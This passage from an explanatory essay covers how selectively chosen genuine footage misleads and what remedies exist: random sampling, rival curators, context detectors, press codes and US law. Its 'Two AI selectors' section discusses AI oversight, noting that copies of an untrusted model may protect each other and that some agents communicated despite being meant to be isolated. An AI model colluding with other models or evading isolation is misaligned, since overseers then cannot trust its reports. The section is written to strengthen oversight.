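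In another of their examples, random checking works better. A speaker has to show that at least two of three yes-or-no facts are in his favour, and the listener can check only one. If he names two facts and she checks one of them at random, she errs 19 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

For the march, the viewer could ask the curator to label every clip in the archive "violent" or "calm" before she draws any. That would commit him to 200 claims she can test, whereas he makes no claims if he sends five clips without comment. A single false label would still have only a 1 in 200 chance of being the one she checks. But many real viewers, unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, can punish a liar. A police force that expected to lose a court case over one false label would have reason to label all 200 clips carefully.

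### Why opposed rivals can bring out the truth

A rival curator knows what he is looking for, so he doesn't have to rely on luck. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between people who supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a decision-maker who is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove her need for both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

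That exception is valuable because most people who watch clips online have neither. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, state the condition: whatever the truth is, at least one provider must want people to know it, and the audience must see every provider's report. If the viewer wrongly believes the march was a riot, the marchers would gain by correcting her, so they open the whole archive to her. If she wrongly believes it was calm, the police do the same. As long as both sides have the evidence and she looks at it, neither mistake can last.

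Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate this with the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, in which mainly Republican congressmen took bribes. Democratic and independent newspapers gave the story much more space and reported more of the key facts than Republican ones, and one Republican paper called the accusation a "lie". Someone who read only a Republican paper was less likely to learn what had happened, but many people in large cities read more than one newspaper.

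### What stops rivals from helping

Rival curators can both have reason to hide the same footage. If a clip shows police officers and march stewards both walking past an injured man, neither the police nor the organisers will publish it. This risk is smallest when one side's loss is always the other's gain. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) models that case and shows that the audience can fail to learn the full truth only in special cases that a slight change in conditions would eliminate.

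Even opposed rivals may hold back if publishing is expensive. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who, like curators of signed footage, can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Each may have different evidence, or none. If publishing is free, a second sender doesn't change what the first reveals. But if it costs money, for example because a lawyer has to blur every face, each sender reveals less when the other reveals more. Each expects the other's evidence to move the audience towards the truth anyway, and so gains less by paying to publish their own. The audience can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one.

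The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than publishing it, costs money. Each sender then reveals more when the other does, and an extra sender always helps. This is a good reason to combine rival curators with penalties for withholding footage, and to make publication cheap.

Unequal access causes a different problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, imagine two drug companies, each of which can publish trial data only on its own drug. Each drug works for 20 percent of patients. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them.

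| | Firm B publishes nothing | Firm B publishes its data |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A publishes nothing** | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| **Firm A publishes its data** | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each firm sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, even though both firms would sell more if both published. If each firm could publish data on the *other's* drug, it would, and patients could learn everything. Competition is sure to help, whatever the senders want, only if each sender could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. For the march, this means giving the organisers and the police the same access to the whole archive, rather than leaving each side with its own recordings.

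Rivals can also mislead in their captions, since a signature doesn't prevent a false caption. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) model sources that can misstate the facts but face larger penalties for larger distortions. Adding a second, opposed source restrains the first but introduces new distortions. In the outcomes they compare, the audience benefits if the second source's penalties for lying are high enough. An anonymous account with no reputation to lose is therefore a weaker check on a curator than a newspaper that somebody can sue.

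Finally, the viewer has to follow the exchange. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out another with useless messages, which is optimistic for social media. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that when paying attention takes enough effort, a person does best to learn from only one of two competing senders. The senders can still end up revealing more, apparently because the person could switch to the other one. But a viewer who follows a single curator out of loyalty won't switch, so the curator lacks that incentive.

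### Two AI selectors

An overseer could have one AI system select the records that count against an agent and another select those in its favour. This could still help if the two systems were copies of one model, since opposed advisers helped human judges in the debate experiments described earlier even though both were copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

Rival curators are weakest against shared blind spots. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that extra news outlets add little if they all reprint the same wire story. Similarly, a second copy of a model adds little if both copies read a glancing blow as "vibration". Using two different models may help less than you would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. This was more common when the models were accurate, came from the same developer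 or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both papers used test questions, so we still don't know how often models overlook the same log entries.

This overlap can make a search look more thorough than it was. Suppose two selectors each find 40 bad entries, and 32 of those are on both lists. If their misses are independent, the log probably contains about 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 bad entries, and they have found 48 of them. Two identical copies would find the same 40, so the same calculation would give a total of 40, with none missing, no matter how many both had overlooked.

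An untrusted model's copies may also share an interest in protecting each other. The Hugging Face agents communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The overseer should therefore choose selectors from different developers if she can, keep them apart, and read a random sample of the entries that neither selected. If that sample contains bad entries, the selectors have missed some, for whatever reason.

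### Someone else's camera

All the remedies so far apply only to footage in the pool. A bystander's phone can record what the curator's cameras missed, or what he deleted before anyone finalized the list of footage. It can also show that he has footage he hasn't released. If a bystander's clip shows an officer with a body camera facing the marchers when the first shove happened, the police can't easily claim that nobody filmed it, and their silence becomes more suspicious.

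To use a stranger's clip, an investigator has to align it with the curator's footage, for example by finding a bang audible in both. She can then see what happened just before the curator's version starts. A second camera can also change the meaning of an event that the first one recorded, as happened with the two videos of the Toronto police shooting. Item-level authentication is useful here because she needs to know that the stranger's clip is real.

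If 20 bystanders each have a 10 percent chance of filming the shove and publishing the footage, the sampling formula gives roughly an 88 percent chance that at least one will. But this assumes that they act independently. If they all take out their phones when they hear shouting, they will all miss what started it.

Extra copies also make footage harder to suppress. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's simplified version of a model by Besley and Prat, someone who wants to suppress a story has to pay each outlet that holds it what that outlet would earn as the only one to publish it. If an exclusive is worth $10,000, silencing 20 outlets costs $200,000.

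In April 2004, CBS News had photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees in Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, but delayed broadcasting them at the Defense Department's request. It broadcast them on 28 April, after learning that the reporter Seymour Hersh had some of the same pictures and was about to publish them in the *New Yorker*. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, this competition was a large part of why CBS went ahead.

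### What each remedy costs and catches

Random sampling is the easiest remedy, but it requires an open archive. The other remedies, including rival curators, depend more on people the viewer doesn't control.

| Remedy | What it costs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Access to a fixed pool, and 40 minutes for 20 two-minute clips | A selection that isn't typical of the pool | Rare events, and anything outside the pool |
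| Checking a random claim | One check, after the curator has committed to a full account | Accounts with many false claims | Most single lies in a long account |
| Rival curator | A second person with equal access, and time to hear both sides | A decisive item that one side wants to hide | Anything both sides want to hide |
| Second AI selector | A second pass through the records | Records that the first selector left out for reasons of its own | Blind spots that the two systems share |
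| Independent recordings | A search for witnesses, and work to match the times | Events that the curator's cameras missed or he deleted | Moments that nobody else filmed |

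## What do context checks, newsroom rules and the law require?

Automated context checks catch many genuine pictures with false captions, but they miss misleading selections in which every caption is true. Under professional codes, journalists and investigators should preserve context, but the choice of material is left to their judgement. US law can force someone to supply the missing part in a few settings, such as a trial or a company's statements to investors. The new AI transparency laws in the European Union and California cover where a file came from but don't address what its publisher left out.

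### How a context check works

An *out-of-context detector* is software that checks whether a picture belongs with its caption. *NepOOC-M* (2026) distinguishes this from deepfake detection, because the picture is authentic and only the caption puts it in the wrong context. Later work builds on two projects from 2021. COSMOS trained software to match captions with objects in a picture, so that it could detect when two captions gave conflicting accounts of the same scene. NewsCLIPpings supplied a large set of test cases. According to *TRUST-VL* (2025), its makers took real news pictures with their captions and replaced the pictures with related ones from other events.

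Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, describe a simple detector that also uses the web:

1. The software searches with the caption to find pictures, and with the picture to find text that has appeared beside it.
2. A model converts the original picture and caption, and the best match of each kind from the web, into lists of numbers. Similar content gets similar lists.
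3. The software compares these four items in pairs, which gives six similarity scores.
4. A small program, trained on labelled examples, uses the scores to decide whether the caption fits.

If a curator labels a clip from an earlier march as today's, a search with one of its frames may find a news page with an earlier date. The text on that page won't match the new caption well, so the scores fall.

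This detector correctly classified 90.0 percent of the NewsCLIPpings test pairs, and a more elaborate version reached 93.3 percent. Papadopoulos and colleagues were sceptical of their own results. The true pairs came from four major news outlets, so search engines often found the identical picture and caption online. The software could do well by learning that a pair with a close match is probably true, without checking any facts. It did much worse when someone had kept the picture and changed only a name, date or place in the caption, which is all a curator needs to do to pass off an old march as a new one.

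The web search is still worth having. *UNMATCH* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that is given only the picture and the claim. On 838 pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, its balanced accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a manual inspection of cases, *XFacta* (2025) found that tracing a picture to pages where it had appeared caught false context better than using the caption to search for pictures.

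### How good are the newest detectors?

In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) reran several detectors alongside a new one that also estimates whether it has enough evidence to decide. The table shows how often three of them were right.

| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MR, by Ni | 91.5% | 77.4% | 86.4% |
| *TRUST-VL* | 90.1% | 74.0% | 83.4% |
| Elaborate version by Papadopoulos and colleagues | 88.2% | 70.3% | 75.3% |

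VERITE is a set of 1,000 picture-and-caption pairs, of which 662 are misleading. A program that labeled every pair misleading would score 66.2 percent, and the best result on the set is only about 11 points higher. XFacta consists of recent real posts and includes doctored pictures and false text as well as false context.

Ni's paper is a single-author preprint without significance tests, so the small gaps between the top two systems may not mean much. On a separate test set, SAFE-MR's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 64.3 percent when Ni removed all outside evidence. The detector would also lack outside evidence for a picture with no earlier history online.

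The ability to decline a case may be more useful than a point or two of accuracy. When SAFE-MR skipped the fifth of cases it rated least certain, it got 8.5 percent of the rest wrong. The error rate was 13.8 percent with the usual method, which skips the cases where a detector's confidence in its answer is lowest.

General-purpose AI models also do well if they can search the web. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models classified each claim as acceptable as presented, compromised, or impossible to settle. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 89.6 percent of the time with search and 62.2 percent without it. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher with search, at 90.5 percent, but made larger errors on average. About half the claims were corrected versions of false ones, which AI wrote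 to balance the test, so the scores don't directly predict accuracy on a normal feed.

A correct verdict can also rest on poor evidence. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,527 images without captions and let them investigate with tools such as reverse image search. Their trained agent reached 79 percent balanced accuracy, but met a strict standard for sufficient evidence in only 52 percent of cases. The second figure matters more for fact-checkers, who have to show readers why a picture misleads.

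### True captions and missing clips

None of these improvements would help the viewer who received five violent clips of the march with the right date and place on each. A detector would search the web, find the same footage with the same description, and correctly report no mismatch. Its input is a clip and a caption, so it doesn't check the 195 other clips.

Rothermel and colleagues rate claims on *context coverage*, which is low when a claim is technically true but leaves out something crucial. They derive the rating from a published fact check, though, so a person must already have found the missing fact.

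Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested whether software can detect misleading omissions. They collected factually correct news previews, each made up of a headline and a picture. Half gave an impression that the full article did not support. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on criminals, while the article stresses public concern that the operations were too aggressive towards ordinary immigrants.

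The best model that Li and colleagues tested without training it for the task, Qwen3-VL-235B, was 86 percent accurate but caught only 76 percent of the misleading previews. A much smaller model that they trained for the task matched its accuracy and caught 88 percent. These scores may be too high, because they kept only previews on which two AI models had agreed.

The detectors could do this because they received the whole article as well as the preview. A program with access to all 200 clips could similarly compare the curator's five with the rest. A newsroom could therefore check for omissions before publication, and an archive could flag unrepresentative selections, but a viewer who has only what the curator sent could not run these checks.

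### Crowd notes and reverse image search

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A note about a picture can also appear on other posts with the same picture, which helps when footage is recycled.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, they fell by only about 12 percent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The study covered false information in general, so it doesn't show how well notes correct a selective but accurate post. To write a note such as "the full video shows a bottle thrown first", a volunteer would need to find the full video.

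Teaching people to check pictures for themselves has had modest results. In *Fighting cheapfakes*, Qian, Shen and Zhang (2023) gave people a short lesson on reverse image search. The lesson made them more likely to say they would use the technique, but no better at identifying pictures with a false context during the experiment.

### What professional codes ask for

The code of ethics of the US National Press Photographers Association calls for photographers to be complete and provide context, and for editing to preserve the integrity of a picture's content and context. Publishing only five violent pictures from a calm march would be hard to reconcile with that. But the code sets no test for completeness and does not require photographers to publish the frames an editor rejected, so applying it depends on the newsroom's judgement.

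Guidance on Content Credentials may reduce what viewers can learn about editing. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) recommends "clean slate stamping" for news publishers. The publisher strips all earlier C2PA data from a file when publishing it, then adds a new record containing its signed identity and only the information it is willing to vouch for.

This is reasonable because the earlier record may reveal where and when a source was filming, and IPTC notes that many tools can't yet remove such details selectively. The viewer gains a named publisher to hold responsible. But if the old record showed that someone had trimmed forty seconds from the clip, she may lose that information. A publisher could avoid this by restating the trim in its new record and keeping the original file privately, but the guidance doesn't require either.

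Investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses have stricter rules for their own files. The Berkeley Protocol, published by the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, covers investigations that use online material. It advises investigators to save each item with its web address, metadata, surrounding context and a hash, and to work on a copy so the preserved version stays unchanged. It also tells them to test more than one explanation of events, which gives them a reason to look for footage that contradicts their first theory.

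The Protocol comes closer than the journalism rules to treating omission as a problem of method. But it can't force a stranger to hand over the rest of a recording, and keeping a full original helps outsiders only if someone can later demand to see it.

### Completing the record in a US court

Under the *rule of completeness*, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when one side in a trial presents only part of a statement, the other side can insist that the court hear the rest, or a related statement, immediately if fairness requires it. The current text is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, which took effect on 1 December 2023.

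The amendment made two changes:

- The completing part can come in despite a *hearsay* objection, which normally keeps out statements made outside court when someone offers them as proof of what they assert. Committee material circulated by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) describes courts that had already taken this view. They reasoned that a party who misleads with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the part that corrects it.
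- The rule now covers all statements. According to John Marshall Law School (2023), this includes unrecorded speech and statements made through conduct or sign language.

The rule's main practical benefit is its timing. Without the rule, the opposing side might have to wait until its own turn to present evidence, and by then jurors may have believed the misleading version for days.

A recording of a speech clearly contains statements, so if someone offered the spliced passage from the BBC's Panorama film in court, Trump's lawyers could use Rule 106 to ask for the words in between. It is less clear whether the rule covers footage of a thrown bottle. The federal rules define a statement as an assertion in speech or writing, or as conduct that a person intends as an assertion. Throwing a bottle is normally neither, so on a literal reading Rule 106 would not let the police demand the clip that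 shows it.

Judges and opposing parties can partly close that gap. Rule 611(a) lets federal judges control the order in which evidence appears, and according to the Colorado material, most courts had used that power or the older common law to admit unrecorded oral statements before the amendment. A judge could reasonably use the same power to have a longer video played immediately. The opposing side can also offer the rest of the footage, and silent footage of an event raises no hearsay problem if nobody in it is asserting anything. In both cases, though, the judge has discretion, and the opposing side needs to know that the longer recording exists.

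### Half-truths and silence

Outside court procedure, US law often distinguishes between saying something misleading and saying nothing. The Supreme Court made this distinction for one securities rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that new international shipping rules would make much less useful. Investors sued because the company had not discussed the rules in its public filings.

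They relied on Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids leaving out an important fact needed to keep "statements made" from being misleading. The Court unanimously held that a *pure omission*, where the speaker says nothing on the subject, does not break this rule, but a *half-truth*, an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, can. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying he had dessert.

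The rule applies to dealings in securities, so it doesn't cover footage of a march, but the distinction is a helpful way to sort curators' choices:

| What the curator does | Closest category |
|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | Pure omission |
| Sends five violent clips without comment | Unclear |
| Sends them with "This is what the march was like" | Half-truth |
| Says "These are five of 200 clips, chosen for their violence" | Neither, if true |

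The second row is the difficult case because the curator has written nothing that the missing clips would contradict, yet many viewers will take the selection as a description of the march. A court that considered only the curator's words would miss that impression, but treating every selection as an implied claim to be representative would put almost all editing at legal risk.

A specific duty to report can take an omission out of the realm of editorial choice. Federal regulators had told Cruise to describe what happened after its collision, so when Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, it omitted something it had a duty to disclose.

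### Do the AI transparency laws cover selection?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text to mark the output, in machine-readable form, as "artificially generated or manipulated". Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties start on 2 August 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* gives the maximum penalty as €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher.

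A system that picks five of 200 clips doesn't generate or change any files, so neither duty applies to the selection. Automatic cropping is less clear-cut. Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter their input or its meaning. Most crops and trims probably qualify. A trim that reverses a clip's meaning would not qualify for the second exemption, but the tool's maker could still argue that trimming is standard editing.

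California's AI Transparency Act began with a similar aim. From August 2026, according to The Decoder, it requires providers of AI generators to embed visible and hidden disclosures in their output. A 2025 amendment extends the act to genuine media. Large platforms must keep and show provenance data from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones must offer users a signed record of capture on devices first produced for sale in the state from January 2028.

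California therefore regulates more than synthetic media, but these provisions apply to each file separately. All five violent clips would carry an accurate disclosure that a camera had captured them, and the law doesn't require anyone to mention the other 195.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends authenticated source records and independent corroboration before any serious decision, because signals about a file's origin can't verify an event. The paper focuses on AI-generated evidence, but independent corroboration would help at least as much against selectively presented genuine footage.

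### Should curators have to disclose the rest?

The best argument for a duty to disclose is that the curator knows how many clips he had and why he picked the ones he showed, and the viewer usually can't find out. Stating "five of 200, chosen for their violence" would take him almost no effort.

Free expression is the most serious legal obstacle in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because choosing what to print is the editor's job. A general duty to publish unused footage would interfere with the same choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices also treated a platform's curation of posts as expression, but they did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Courts might therefore uphold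 a disclosure rule for such feeds, though they would strike down one for newspapers.

Privacy is another objection to requiring disclosure of footage, and a government could use such a requirement as a pretext to look for a reporter's sources. Disclosing only a list of clips would avoid much of the harm, though a clip's time and place can still expose someone who filmed alone.

"The rest" also has no natural limit. For a two-minute news report, it might mean the three hours that one crew recorded, everything the newsroom received that day, or every phone video in the city. Every editor leaves out nearly all the available material, and a law that treated this as suspicious would lead to either constant disputes or a standard disclaimer that most people would ignore.

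These objections are strong against a general duty but much weaker when someone is already obliged to inform a particular body, the record has clear limits, and the recipient can't get it elsewhere. A company reporting a crash to its regulator meets these conditions, as does a police force answering a complaint about an arrest that its own cameras filmed. An AI developer could accept the same duty by contract and let an auditor inspect any log, not only those an AI system selected. In each case the recipient can keep the material confidential, so the duty need not expose bystanders to the public or control what editors publish.

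Rule 106 suggests a way to keep such a duty manageable. The party who suspects an omission asks for specific omitted material, and a judge decides whether fairness requires it. Outside court, the regulator or auditor would also need a list of existing recordings to know what to ask for.
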